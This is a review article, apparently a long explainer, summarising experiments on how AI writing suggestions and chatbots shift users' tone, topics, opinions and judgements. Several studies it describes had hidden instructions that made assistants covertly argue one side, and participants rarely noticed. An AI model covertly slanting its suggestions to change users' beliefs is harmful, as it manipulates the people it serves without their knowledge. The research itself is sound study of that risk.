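Some rewordings repeated the opponent's argument but attributed it to the opponent, as in "You feel that stricter laws would save lives." The theory that people come to believe what they write applies much better to sentences that commit the sender to the claim, such as "Stricter laws would save lives," and this tool was designed not to produce those.

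Views on guns are also harder to change than tone. People choose a tone for each message, but many Americans have held their views on guns for years and share them with friends and family. The chats averaged about 12 messages, which gave little opportunity to change such established views.

Even the improvement in respect did not last. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no remaining effect.

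### Benefit, distortion or both

In research on AI-assisted writing, distortion means a systematic difference between how readers see a writer from AI-assisted text and from the writer's own text. Smart replies probably do distort in this sense, because partners in the first crowdworker experiment found people who used them more cooperative. But readers may not be worse informed. For example, a man who is fond of his sister but answers all her messages with "ok" gives her the wrong impression without AI. If he instead taps his phone's suggestion, "Can't wait to see you!", she gets a more accurate impression of how he feels.

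In the crowdworker experiment, people whose partners used smart replies rated those partners as friendlier, but people who had the smart-reply buttons themselves did not rate their partners as friendlier or more cooperative. Recipients may therefore have seen more warmth than senders felt. This evidence is tentative, because the two estimates come from different calculations, and someone can behave cooperatively without feeling closer to the other person.

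A better experiment would randomly assign the buttons, ask senders privately how they feel about the other person or the plan, and ask recipients to guess the senders' answers. If recipients guess more accurately with the buttons, the positive tone is a benefit with few drawbacks. If they are happier but guess less accurately, the tone both benefits and misleads them, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the benefit is worth the distortion.

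Behaviour would be more convincing evidence than ratings. Röttger and colleagues had 802 readers play a Trust Game with people whose paragraphs they had read, some written with AI and some without. In the game, players decide how much money to entrust to a stranger who may not return it. Playing it after a chat with smart replies would show whether people entrust more money to senders who seem warmer, and whether those senders return it.

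Such an experiment would also have to last longer than a seven-minute chat between strangers. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), about half of the participants said that AI helped them manage their real relationships, and one partly credited it for his having a girlfriend. Others noticed little difference. People who found AI helpful tended to use it less over time, because they felt they had learned to communicate well on their own. These are people's own accounts, however, and some had asked AI for advice on what to do next, which is quite different from tapping a suggested reply.

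An email company could run a more direct test by giving the buttons to a random half of its users for several months and tracking whether people in each half attend the events they say yes to. If people with the buttons accept more invitations and attend just as reliably, their hosts have gained guests. If they more often accept and then don't attend, then even hosts who were pleased to get the reply were misled.

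## Do suggestions change what people write about?

In Argyle and colleagues' gun-policy experiment, the topics stayed the same, but the assistant only reworded messages people had already written. An inline completion appears while the writer is still working out what to say next, so it has more opportunity to change the subject as well as the wording.

### How a suggestion gets into an essay

In traditional theories of writing, a person reads the question, recalls relevant experiences and facts, and turns them into sentences. Bhat and colleagues argue that inline completions change this order. In what they call reactive writing, the writer reads a suggested idea, decides whether she agrees with it, and only then searches her memory for something to add.

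This account comes from 19 interviews. Each participant wrote a short statement on whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that the researchers had randomly set to praise or criticise it. In the replay straight afterwards, the interviewer paused the recording when a suggestion appeared or when the participant accepted or changed one, and asked what they had been thinking.

One participant, P7, went through all three steps of the process, starting with attention capture. P7 had planned to write about how social media helps people with particular interests, such as hobbies or philosophical debates. As P7 started typing, the assistant produced text "along the lines of what I was thinking", and P7 began reading it.

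The researchers call the second step agreement-governed inclusion, meaning that writers keep what they agree with. P7 kept some suggestions that "weren't things that I would have written myself specifically" merely because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say".

The third step is post-hoc personalisation, in which writers adapt the text they have accepted. P7 deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because P7 was unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The accepted sentences also seemed generic to P7, who explained how social media connects people around the world and added a personal experience.

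P7 would probably have praised social media without the assistant. But P7 had planned to write about people with unusual interests, and at least part of the essay supported a much broader claim that the assistant had supplied.

Other participants moved further from their plans. P15 meant to write mostly about the benefits, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Even rejected suggestions could set the topic. P5 and P12 disliked the assistant's suggestions and wrote arguments against them. P6, a trained writer, tried to type fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

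The participants described their original plans from memory after seeing the suggestions, so they may have misremembered what they had planned. Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) partly addressed this problem in an earlier study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, by asking 14 amateur writers in India to think aloud while writing film reviews. These writers also changed their plans in response to suggestions, and borrowed parts of suggestions even when they disagreed with the whole.

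### What the logs add

Bhat and colleagues took the 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote about the same question. Of these writers, 462 had no assistant, 423 had a positive one and 406 had a critical one.

Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but spent only about 7.5% less time writing than people working alone (roughly 249 seconds on average, compared with 269). Suggestions appeared only when the writer had stopped typing, and they were on screen for about 110 seconds. Based on how long people without an assistant paused, the researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible to that group for only 72 seconds. Writers with an assistant probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading and judging suggestions, which fits the idea of attention capture.

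The researchers then used language models to sort the essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as loneliness, privacy and addiction. They reported the link between seeing a topic and writing about it as an odds ratio. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high when the writer had seen at least one suggestion about it. This figure is an odds ratio, so the probability was higher by a smaller factor, which depends on how often writers mention the topic without a suggestion. Suppose 20% of writers who see no suggestion about loneliness mention it. Their odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.97 gives odds of 0.99, or a probability of about 50%, so loneliness would be two and a half times as likely to appear. If 50% mentioned it without a suggestion,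 about 80% would mention it with one.

When the researchers counted only text that writers composed themselves, the odds ratio fell to 1.65. With that ratio, the share mentioning loneliness in the first example would rise from 20% to 29%.

### Did the idea come from the writer or the assistant?

These ratios don't measure how much the suggestions changed the essays, because the suggestions depended on what people had already typed. The analysis also added up topics over the whole session, so it counted suggestions about addiction even if they appeared after the writer had dealt with the subject.

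Some topics are also more popular than others. Most people asked about social media will think of keeping up with friends, and few will think of corporate accountability. A language model trained on what people write is likely to suggest the popular topics more often too. The researchers' formula didn't adjust for this, or for the tendency of people who write longer essays to see more suggestions and cover more topics. Both would produce a ratio above 1 even if every writer ignored the assistant.

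The lower figure, 1.65, could also be too low an estimate of the assistant's influence, because a writer who accepts a suggested sentence about loneliness may see no need to write one herself.

The comparison between the two assistants is much better evidence, because the original experiment assigned them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, while people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' essays. Ideas the writers already had can't explain these differences between the groups, so an assistant's slant does change what people write about.

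However, this comparison includes the suggested text that people accepted, so it doesn't show how much the suggestions changed the sentences people wrote themselves. It also can't separate the suggestions' effect on topics from their effect on opinions. If the assistant nudges someone into criticising social media, that person might think of addiction without further help.

### Changing the topic without taking a side

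An experiment on personal introductions avoids the second problem. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a site for hosting travellers. They trained three assistants on sentences from Airbnb profiles, one to suggest mostly text about interests, one about work and one about hospitality. Each participant got one at random, without knowing which. The table gives the average number of words people wrote on each topic.

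| Topic | Interests assistant | Work assistant | Hospitality assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote more than twice as much about their jobs and education with the work assistant as with either of the other two. With a different assistant, the same person might have described themselves to guests as a keen cook instead of a schoolteacher. Both descriptions could be accurate, and neither assistant would have tried to persuade the person of anything.

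The effect on hospitality was weaker. Poddar and colleagues think this is because everyone was writing to guests and had plenty to say about hosting anyway. If they are right, suggestions most influence topics that a writer could easily leave out.

The researchers also report that the differences remained after they adjusted for how many suggested words people accepted, which they take as a sign that merely seeing suggestions influenced people. This evidence is weak because people chose how many to accept, so the adjustment loses the benefit of random assignment.

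The two people who sorted the sentences by topic knew which assistant each writer had used, which could have affected their judgments. Every writer had an assistant, so the study could not compare them with people writing alone.

### Losing the details

Suggestions can change a text's content even when nobody has biased them towards a topic or opinion. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each write captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard. The keyboard always offered three possible next words for four of the captions, never offered them for another four, and offered them for the remaining four only when its predictive model was fairly confident.

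The researchers called a word predictable if it was among the model's top three guesses before the writer typed its first letter. They could check this afterwards for any caption, including those written without suggestions, so they could compare writing with and without suggestions, a comparison the self-introduction experiment lacked.

Captions written without suggestions averaged 6.7 words that the model would not have predicted, compared with 5.5 when suggestions were always visible, a drop of about a sixth. They were also slightly longer, at 14.6 words instead of 13.9. The unpredictable words often carry the detail. The paper's example of a fairly predictable caption is "a train pulling into a quaint train station". A less predictable one for the same photograph mentioned that the train was old and brown and that there was a baby-blue building beside it.

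Arnold and colleagues suggest two explanations. A writer may replace the word she had in mind with a suggested one, such as "man" instead of "hitter". Or she may skip a word. If she is about to type "green tennis court" and the keyboard offers "tennis", she may tap it and leave out "green". The researchers came up with the second explanation after seeing their results, so it needs a separate test.

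Saving effort can't be the whole reason, because people wrote longer captions without suggestions, even though they had to type every letter. The researchers had also promised a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions, which gave people a reason to include details.

The participants still much preferred suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped them most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose the one that always offered suggestions 206 times and the one that never did 20 times. The researchers warn that the results may not apply to persuasive or longer writing. The photograph also determines what a caption is about, so this experiment shows a loss of detail rather than a change of topic.

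### Where writers resisted

Writers take up some suggested ideas more readily than others. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) tested whether single-word suggestions affect gender stereotypes in short stories. They analysed 2,865 stories that 414 people wrote on a simulated phone keyboard, continuing openings such as a visit to the doctor. Some participants had no suggestions. For the others, the software suggested words meant to steer the characters in each story either towards a stereotype, such as a male doctor, or against it.

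The table shows how many stereotypical characters people wrote for each counter-stereotypical one. This means men per woman for the detective, president and doctor, and opposite-sex partners per same-sex partner for the weddings.

| Story | No suggestions | Stereotypical suggestions | Counter-stereotypical suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
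| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Joe's wedding | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Sherry's wedding | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Stereotypical suggestions made no statistically significant difference to any of these stories. The seemingly large change for the president rests on few cases, since the published figures imply only three female presidents in each group, among 74 stories without suggestions and 176 with them. People already wrote such stereotypical stories without suggestions that the suggestions could change little.

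Although the software suggested only one word at a time, counter-stereotypical suggestions had a significant effect in every case except Joe's wedding. But they never reversed the stereotype, even though the software was pushing in only one direction. Writers were more willing to accept a word that made the detective a man, so Baumler and Daumé estimate that a keyboard suggesting male and female detectives equally often would produce stories in which only about a quarter of the detectives were women.

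The ratio for Joe fell from 12 to 3, but people wrote only about 29 stories about him without suggestions, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real effect. The suggestions more clearly failed to make the president threatening. Only eight of the 162 stories written with suggestions designed to do this had a threatening president.

Baumler and Daumé suggest that stereotypes may be harder to shift than opinions about social media, and that single words may have less influence than whole sentences. The setting may also matter. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which evaluators wrote about people called John and Jennifer. Suggesting analytical and confident language for Jennifer changed the evaluators' wording and largely closed the gap between the salaries they offered the two.

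### Why writers feel in control

When the interviewer asked whether the assistant had influenced P7, P7 said no, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". The other suggestions could still have influenced P7. P2 noticed drifting from a neutral position but didn't mind, because P2 could always change the text back.

Writers in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) gave similar reasons for feeling in control. Some said they chose when to ask the AI for text, and others said they could still delete and edit as usual. But three of the 19 people in the replay interviews found the assistant a constant intrusion, and *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites earlier research in which people felt less in control as the AI did more.

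In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing how a writing assistant works makes people more careful with it. The 48 participants had little experience of such tools. Everyone watched a video on how to use the assistant, and for half of them the video also explained how it worked. They then wrote a cover letter while the assistant occasionally suggested text with deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes.

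In a pilot with eight people, those who saw the explanation accepted fewer faulty suggestions, but in the main experiment, those who saw it tended to accept more, and their letters contained more errors. The researchers think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. They also concluded from the interviews that people's sense of control depended more on what the editor let them do than on what they knew about the assistant.

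The experiment was small, and people who use these tools every day may be more alert. But almost any writer would want to remove a spelling mistake from a job application, and would have much less reason to question a well-written sentence they agree with, even on a topic they hadn't planned to mention.

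## Does writing with a biased assistant change beliefs?

In three experiments, each with more than a thousand participants, writing with an opinionated assistant moved people's reported opinions towards the assistant's. The shift was moderate, but all three measured it soon after the writing, so it might not last until the next day.

### An essay about social media

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. They wanted a question that was easy to discuss and on which few people had entrenched views. About a third of the participants wrote alone, a third had an assistant that praised social media, and the rest had one that criticised it.

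The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The software put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This worked unless a participant argued strongly for the other side. GPT-3's suggestions then tended to support her view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side, but only 62% of its endings to sentences participants had begun did. A company that planted a bias less forcefully might have little effect on people with firm views, because its assistant's suggestions would soon support those views.

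To measure expressed opinion, the researchers had 500 other people mark sentences from the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. People who wrote alone argued that it is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Participants were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good with the supportive assistant, and 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad with the critical one. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are presumably odds ratios. If so, the supportive assistant would raise the share of favourable sentences from 28% to about 44%, and the critical one would raise the share of unfavourable sentences from 38% to about 55%.

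The researchers also reported the results as effect sizes, which make it possible to compare changes in essays with changes in survey answers:

d = (average with the assistant − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average essay by 0.29 towards its own side. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ, was 0.58, so the effect size (d) was 0.5.

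Haste explains part of the shift. About one participant in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post, and people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted by 0.38. But those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write the required five sentences, still shifted by 0.20.

Participants then answered a survey whose main question, whether social media is good for society, did not come immediately after the writing task. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the supportive assistant. The supportive assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, about two-fifths of the effect on the essays. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 would move someone from the middle of the group past about 9% of its members.

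The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view can commit people to it. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions roughly equal, but the recalled opinions also differed between groups, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have forgotten their earlier opinion, or adjusted their memory of it to fit the answer they had just given. That would help explain why so few noticed any influence, since they would have believed they had held the same view all along.

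Only 10% of people whose recalled opinion matched the assistant's said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. More than half of the people it disagreed with still called the suggestions balanced. People were also slightly more willing to admit being influenced when the assistant agreed with them. About a third of this group thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of those it disagreed with.

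### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues published two further experiments in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first, as Dolan describes it, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. Some wrote alone. Others saw inline completions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group got no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments for testing before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to hide the study's purpose.

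On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had the inline completions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who wrote alone. That is roughly equivalent to half the group moving one step, say from "not sure" to leaning yes, and the other half not changing. The list of arguments had a smaller effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four issues, and the assistant used GPT-4. According to Cornell's press release, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), the assistant took the liberal side on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and the conservative side on fracking and voting rights for felons. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. People with the assistant moved towards its side, while people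 without it did not.

This answers a doubt about the 2023 experiment, which used a single topic chosen because few people had entrenched views on it. Many Americans, by contrast, have strong opinions about the death penalty. According to the release, attitudes also shifted among people of different political leanings, so the effect does not seem to come only from liberals accepting liberal sentences. It would be useful to know whether people with the firmest views moved as far as the undecided, since the average could combine a large shift among people who had hardly thought about fracking with no shift among those who had campaigned against it.

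### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that these participants' attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci's own phrase, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", could mean only that the average shifted even with these people counted in it.

If the stronger version is right, it is an important result. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so comparing only those who accepted nothing with everyone who wrote alone loses the benefit of random assignment. But this comparison probably makes the effect look smaller than it is. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted less from an assistant that contradicted them, so those who rejected every suggestion supporting standardised testing were probably more opposed to it than average at the start. If they still finished more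 favourable than people who wrote alone, the suggestions are the most likely reason.

Again, few participants seemed aware of the bias or its effect on them. Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

### Four explanations

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the shift could come from cognitive dissonance (discomfort at having written something one doesn't believe), self-perception (inferring one's opinion from what one wrote) or biased scanning (thinking more readily of one side's arguments). A simpler possibility is that the suggestions told people something they didn't know and found convincing.

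The explanations make different predictions, which the table sets out in simplified form.

| Explanation | Must the person write the argument herself? | Should it matter that she was free to refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Yes | Yes |
| Self-perception | Yes | Yes |
| Biased scanning | No, but she must think about it | Not much |
| Plain information | No | No |

Freedom matters in dissonance theory because someone ordered to write an essay has an excuse for writing it. It matters in self-perception theory because she learns little about her own opinion from an essay she had to write.

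Psychologists have tested this prediction without AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known kind of experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The 1983 experiment they used as a model had only 30 participants and reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

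In the new version, students had up to five minutes to write short arguments for a policy they opposed, such as raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter told some of them to begin. Others heard that the task was completely voluntary and signed a form to confirm it. This second group felt much freer to refuse, rating their freedom 6.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.4 in the first group. But their attitudes to the policy afterwards differed from the first group's by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

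Vaidis and colleagues also had some students write a neutral essay on another topic. Students who had freely argued for the policy did end up more favourable to it than students who had freely written the neutral essay. So arguing for a position seems to move people towards it, but the feeling of having chosen to argue for it does not seem to be the cause. This counts against dissonance theory, and it does not fit well with self-perception theory either.

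Dissonance is not a very natural explanation for any change in belief that comes from writing with an assistant. The students knew they were arguing against their own view, whereas someone using inline completions can reject any sentence she disagrees with. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly kept suggestions they agreed with, so they had little to feel uncomfortable about.

People who accept no suggestions are a problem for both theories, because a writer can't infer her opinion from a sentence she refused to write. The theories can still apply if the suggestions changed the sentences she composed herself, and the logs from the 2023 experiment contain some evidence that they changed the topics. But biased scanning explains the result more directly, because she has to read and consider an argument to reject it.

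Jakesch and colleagues also considered a social explanation, that people defer to an assistant that seems expert. Even among participants whose views its suggestions contradicted, only 15% said the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise. But these participants did not indicate in their written comments that they felt obliged to go along with it.

### What the list of arguments rules out

People who read the arguments in a list shifted less than people who met them one at a time in inline completions while writing. This is the best evidence that information alone doesn't explain the shift, and that something about the inline completions adds to the effect.

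Self-persuasion may not be what made the completions more persuasive than the list. The AI produced the list before the experiment but generated the completions in response to what each person had just typed, so a completion can supply an argument when the writer needs it. It also appears when she has stopped typing and has little else to look at, while a list is easy to skim. And a writer who pauses often may see far more text in favor of testing than a list contains. Any of these differences could make the same information more persuasive, even if she wrote none of it herself.

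The list group also wrote essays, and some participants presumably used arguments from the list. If so, they too could have persuaded themselves by writing, and the experiment compared two groups that each combined reading with writing.

A better control would pair each writer with a reader who writes nothing. The reader would watch the writer's essay develop and see the same suggestions for the same length of time. If readers' beliefs shifted as much as writers' beliefs, the arguments and their timing would be enough to explain the effect. If writers' beliefs shifted more, composing the essay would have an effect of its own.

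Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the explanation that the assistant influenced people simply by informing them. If it had convinced people with good arguments, they say, its influence should have grown over the essay, but the essays leaned towards the assistant's side by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. This is weak evidence, because the essays include the suggested text that people accepted. If the model supplied the same share of every sentence, the essay would lean steadily even while the writer's own opinion was changing gradually.

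For now, biased scanning fits the results best, though information that was new to the writer probably contributed too. If so, the effect is less strange than the phrase "latent persuasion" suggests. An assistant that keeps raising one side's arguments makes them easier to think of, and people asked for an opinion a few minutes later tend to use whatever comes to mind.

### Reasons for doubt

Participants in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they thought the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. If only these people adjusted their answers, and nobody's real opinion changed, each of them would have had to move by 0.2 ÷ 0.14, or about 1.4 standard deviations, to produce an average shift of 0.2. That seems implausible, particularly since those who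 already agreed with the assistant had little room to move.

The wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just argued for standardised testing in an essay the researchers will read may be reluctant to say a few minutes later that she is unsure about it. Her survey answer would then match her essay, though her belief might not have changed. Adding questions on unrelated topics doesn't solve this, because she will still recognise the question about testing.

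The models used, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old and write less well than current models. Current models may find better arguments, but they might also follow the writer's own reasoning more closely and so challenge her less. The shift was larger with the later models tested, but the topics and survey questions also changed, so this comparison is only weak evidence on whether better models persuade more.

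All three experiments used a deliberately biased assistant, and Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman worked on both papers. A replication by other researchers would now be more useful than a fourth experiment by the same group. Other researchers have found no change in beliefs, but their studies don't really count as failed replications. Argyle and colleagues' gun-policy assistant took no side, and Arnold and colleagues' restaurant experiment had only 38 participants.

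### Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot

The best evidence on planted bias in ordinary use comes from chatbots. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the existing views of 1,422 of these people on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this in a sentence or two whenever a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation.

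Eight weeks of using a biased assistant moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (plausible range zero to about 0.07), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about basic income. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points.

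The covert chatbot rarely argued its side because the topic seldom came up. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, but only about 3.4% of those conversations touched on basic income. After five weeks, a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page, which raised that share to 60% by the end. On average, each person had about 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. The sentences that named the policy typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

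The secret instruction had a smaller effect than the open conversation only partly because people rarely heard the assigned argument. The instruction raised the share of people who heard it at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as people whose chats had offered few, but their views shifted no more.

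This result doesn't show that biased writing assistants are harmless, because the two kinds of software reach people differently. The chatbot had to wait for an opening and then change the subject slightly, whereas a writing assistant's suggestions all bear on a subject the writer has already chosen. A writer who accepts a suggestion also presents it as her own opinion, while the chatbot's remarks about basic income remained the chatbot's. People also noticed the chatbot's persuasion a little, since those with the covert version were slightly more likely than others to say it was trying to persuade them, and were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

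A smaller test by Velez and colleagues, run before the main experiment, comes closer to co-writing because the subject was fixed, as it is in an essay. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The table compares the results.

| Experiment | How people met the bias | Shift in held opinion (standard deviations) |
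|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Velez and colleagues, early test | Discussed social media with a covertly biased chatbot | 0.17 |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Used a chatbot for eight weeks that sometimes raised basic income | 0.03 |
| Velez and colleagues, open | Had one conversation with a chatbot that argued about basic income | 0.36 |

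The shifts in the top two rows are about the same size, although the studies asked different questions and had different comparison groups. This suggests that the subject of the conversation matters a lot, and that putting the argument in one's own essay may add less than self-persuasion theory implies. Measuring how much it adds would require a direct comparison using the same arguments and survey.

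People rarely discuss politics, which also limits how much writing assistants can change a population's political beliefs. The average effect is the effect on the people reached multiplied by the share reached. The co-writing experiments assigned everyone a topic, but few people ever need to write about fracking. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, only 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion.

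Naaman gives the example of an election decided by 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. If 2% of the state's seven million voters, or 140,000 people, wrote about the election with a biased assistant, it would have to change the vote of one in seven of them to shift 20,000 votes. For comparison, the supportive assistant in the 2023 experiment raised the share of people who said social media is good for society by ten percentage points, but that was a survey answer on a subject about which few had firm opinions. A biased assistant is more likely to matter among people who write about policy for work, or on an issue that suddenly has many people writing to their representatives.

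### How long the shift might last

The early test by Velez and colleagues also offers the closest thing to evidence on how long the effect lasts. They removed the secret instructions after about a week and kept asking people about social media. The shift fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for most of the next five, and was 0.03 after nine weeks, no longer distinguishable from zero. They did not preregister this analysis, and each estimate is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades over weeks.

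In the main experiment, the covert effect looked larger among people who had a conversation offering an opening for basic income within a day of the final survey (0.10) than among those who had one within a week (0.06). People chose when to have these conversations, so the difference is only a hint that the influence wears off quickly. Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was already so small.

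Opinions formed while writing could last longer. In the four studies in *Discovery of Reliable Attitude Change Persistence Resulting from a Transmitter Tuning Set*, 508 people read persuasive messages, some expecting to pass the contents on to others. Two to five months later, those who had expected to do so had kept their changed attitudes more consistently than the rest. Someone writing a letter or a post is also preparing to tell other people something. But the participants knew they were reading an argument and read it to explain it. A writer who accepts a suggested sentence with the tab key may give it much less attention.

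An experiment to settle the question would need to survey people long after they wrote, in a setting they didn't connect with the essay. Researchers could ask several thousand people for their views on a dozen issues, wait a month, and then have them write about one of those issues with an assistant that favours one side, one that favours the other, or no assistant. Half would write once, and the other half would write about the same issue every week for eight weeks, because real users return to their assistants and a small effect might accumulate.

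Each person would then report her opinion only once, after a randomly chosen delay of a day, a week, a month or three months. If the researchers surveyed everyone at every point, people might repeat their earlier answers, which would make a passing shift look permanent. The survey should also appear to come from an unrelated organisation, so that people don't feel bound to agree with their own essays.

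The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, is:

people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

In the 2023 experiment, the opinions of people with the two opposing assistants ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If three-quarters of that gap had closed after three months, 0.1 would remain, and detecting it would take about 1,600 people per assistant at that point. Velez and colleagues retained 81% of their participants, so at a similar rate the researchers would need to start with about 2,000 people for each assistant at each of the longer delays. Adjusting for participants' opinions a month before the essay would reduce these numbers considerably.

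The researchers could not tell participants about the bias until the last survey was over, which would leave them with a planted opinion for up to three months. That is a good reason to choose a low-stakes issue, such as whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year. If the gap closed within days for both halves, a letter written with a biased assistant would mislead its readers for longer than it misled its author. If the gap closed after one essay but persisted after eight, the greatest risk would be to people who write about the same issue every week, such as staff who draft a politician's letters.

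## Do suggestions change decisions?

A person can act on a suggestion without changing her mind, as the resident would if she went to the Mill Street meeting only because she had tapped "Count me in!" Sometimes the text is itself the decision, as when a doctor tells a patient to come in or a peer reviewer scores a paper.

The most detailed experiments concern AI judgements in general, not suggested replies. Researchers show people an AI's answer to a question and see whether they change their own. Studies of doctors' messages and data labelling are closer to suggested replies, because people approve or edit something the AI prepared for them to submit as their own.

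### When an AI gives a different answer

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but an initial group of 50 people judged 53% of all the sets to be sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad. The model probably exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent, and a model that can't find much of a pattern can still improve its score by favouring the more common answer.

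Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each. After each answer, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. They changed it on 32.7% of the trials where the model disagreed with them and 0.3% of those where it agreed. People who were shown no other answer changed theirs about 4% of the time, so second thoughts explain little of the switching.

Switching to the model's answer in a third of disagreements was not necessarily a mistake. The first group judged about 63% of the sets correctly and the model about 66%. If the new participants were as accurate as the first group, and their errors were unrelated to the model's, the model would have been right in about 53% of disagreements.

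More troublingly, people learned the model's bias and applied it in their initial answers, which they gave before seeing the model's. Before they began working with the model, they called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. Over the 300 trials, the share of initial answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last.

Glickman and Sharot also varied where the answers came from and what they told participants about them. The table shows how often people switched when the other answer differed from theirs.

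| Source of the other answer | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

Believing that the answer came from an AI roughly doubled or tripled how often participants switched. They had heard that the AI was trained for the task, and may have assumed it was better at it than they were. Suggested replies aren't presented as expert advice, so the figure of one in three may overstate how readily people defer to them. Participants also saw the faces for only half a second, whereas someone answering an invitation usually knows whether she wants to go.

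### Recommendations and stereotypes

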